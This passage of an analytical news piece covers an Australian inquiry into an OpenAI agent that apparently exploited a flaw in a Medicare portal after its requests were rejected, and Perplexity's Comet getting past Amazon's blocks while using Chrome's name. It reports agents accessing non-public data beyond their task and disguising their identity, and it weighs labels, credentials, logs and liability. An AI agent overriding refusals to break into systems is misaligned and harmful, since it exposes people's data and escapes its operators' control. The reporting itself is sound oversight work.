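OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Asked why it had not gone to ministers, he said that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

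The committee also heard that the problem went beyond Medicare. In September the deputy prime minister had described the agent's contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal". By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things nobody had intended. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of its own records and found no similar case in Australia.

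Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. As a result, it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. The faster warning is a clear improvement, but an agent had again got into a government system, months after the first case.

The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. It released the emails and text messages on 23 November. It was also considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI supported, and it planned AI safety legislation for 2027.

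### Who had agreed to what

| Question | Comet on Amazon | OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task? | A customer | OpenAI |
| Whose account did the agent use? | The customer's | Nobody's |
| What did the site's owner allow? | Shopping by customers, but not by undisclosed agents | Public use of aggregated statistics |
| How did the owner refuse? | Conditions of use, requests, a block and a letter | The portal rejected the agent's requests |
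| Who got around the refusal? | Perplexity's staff, according to Amazon | The agent |

Amazon's customers could give Comet permission to use their accounts. The dispute is about whether the customers also needed Amazon's permission to use the tool. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could authorise its agent to do research, but only Services Australia could authorise the agent to access its internal files, and it had not done so.

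OpenAI also says it did not intend the agent to break in. In Adept's licence search, the person who wrote the workflow had told the agent to solve the CAPTCHA. But the Australian agent was asked for statistics, and that request cannot reasonably imply permission to exploit a security flaw. The agent apparently treated the portal's refusals as obstacles to finding the answer.

### What labels, credentials and logs could settle

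If Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have distinguished the Assistant's visits from a person's and decided how to treat them. That would settle the complaint about disguise, but not whether Amazon may turn away software a customer has chosen. Perplexity fears that identification would let Amazon do so. A name is also easy to fake, as Comet's use of Chrome's name shows, so a reliable system would need proof of identity.

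A label would have helped less in Australia. Services Australia could have used it to find out whom to contact, but only after somebody had noticed the intrusion. The flaw let the agent send instructions without logging in, so the server would have run them regardless of the name attached.

A separate agent credential is a login that a site issues for one agent, with its own permissions. A customer could let an agent search Amazon and fill a cart but not pay, then cancel its access without changing the main password. The credential would also record that the customer had agreed to the agent's access. Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, which protects the passwords but doesn't limit what the agent can do once logged in.

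But only Amazon can issue such credentials for its own store. Unless a law or contract required it to issue them, the system would give Amazon the final decision over access, a power Perplexity disputes. In the Medicare case, the agent never needed a login, so a separate one would have changed nothing. Limits on OpenAI's side would have been more useful. There, least privilege could have meant a list of permitted websites or a block on unusual requests.

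Activity logs are most useful for settling facts. In Amazon's case, they could show what the customer asked for, which clicks Perplexity's servers chose and which computer contacted Amazon, the fact on which the August ruling depended. Logs could help a court decide whether Amazon's new accusation about Perplexity's servers is true. They would also help a customer prove that the agent, not the customer, chose the wrong product.

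OpenAI had records of what its agent did in June but took almost two months to find the incident in them. In October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar cases. Logs protect people only if a person or program checks them in time, and even a perfect log doesn't settle whose permission an agent needs.

### Who bears the loss

For now, Amazon bears the cost of detecting and blocking Comet, which it had hoped to recover under the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit left other routes open, including tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm caused by another party. Amazon can therefore still try to recover the money from Perplexity, but no court has yet ruled that Perplexity must pay.

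A customer whose agent orders the wrong printer or leaks a password is in a weaker position. The ruling doesn't decide whether Perplexity, Amazon or the customer should pay. If Perplexity's terms disclaim responsibility for data security, as Amazon's letter says, the customer may have to bear the loss before challenging those terms.

Customers could also face claims from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users for breaking those terms, or even under the CFAA. According to HaystackID, Mike Masnick of the news site Techdirt similarly concludes that the risk passes from the company that makes the tool to the person who sends it.

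This is in tension with the court's wish to protect users from criminal liability. The court treated the customer as the one who "accesses" Amazon, but didn't say that this access is unauthorised. Customers normally have Amazon's permission to shop in their own accounts, so a hacking claim looks harder to win than a breach of contract claim. That could change if Amazon suspended an account and the customer sent the agent back into it.

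A provider may also become legally responsible if it does enough to help its users. Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against the software provider RMG. As he understands it, customers ran RMG's software to buy scarce tickets, while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. Goldman warns that nobody yet knows how much help makes a provider responsible.

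No customer shares responsibility in the Medicare case, because OpenAI built the agent, ran it and set its task. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, which doesn't apply in Australia, OpenAI would probably be the party that accessed the portal. A hacking law that requires intent could still be hard to apply, because OpenAI denies having had any, and one of the American appeal judges had asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. A negligence claim might fit the facts better.

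At the time of the October hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. Services Australia had meanwhile used its own staff to confirm the flaw, search logs and take the portal offline. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites against agents. The advice is sensible because other people may send agents to break in on purpose, but it leaves site owners paying for some of the protection against agents they never invited.
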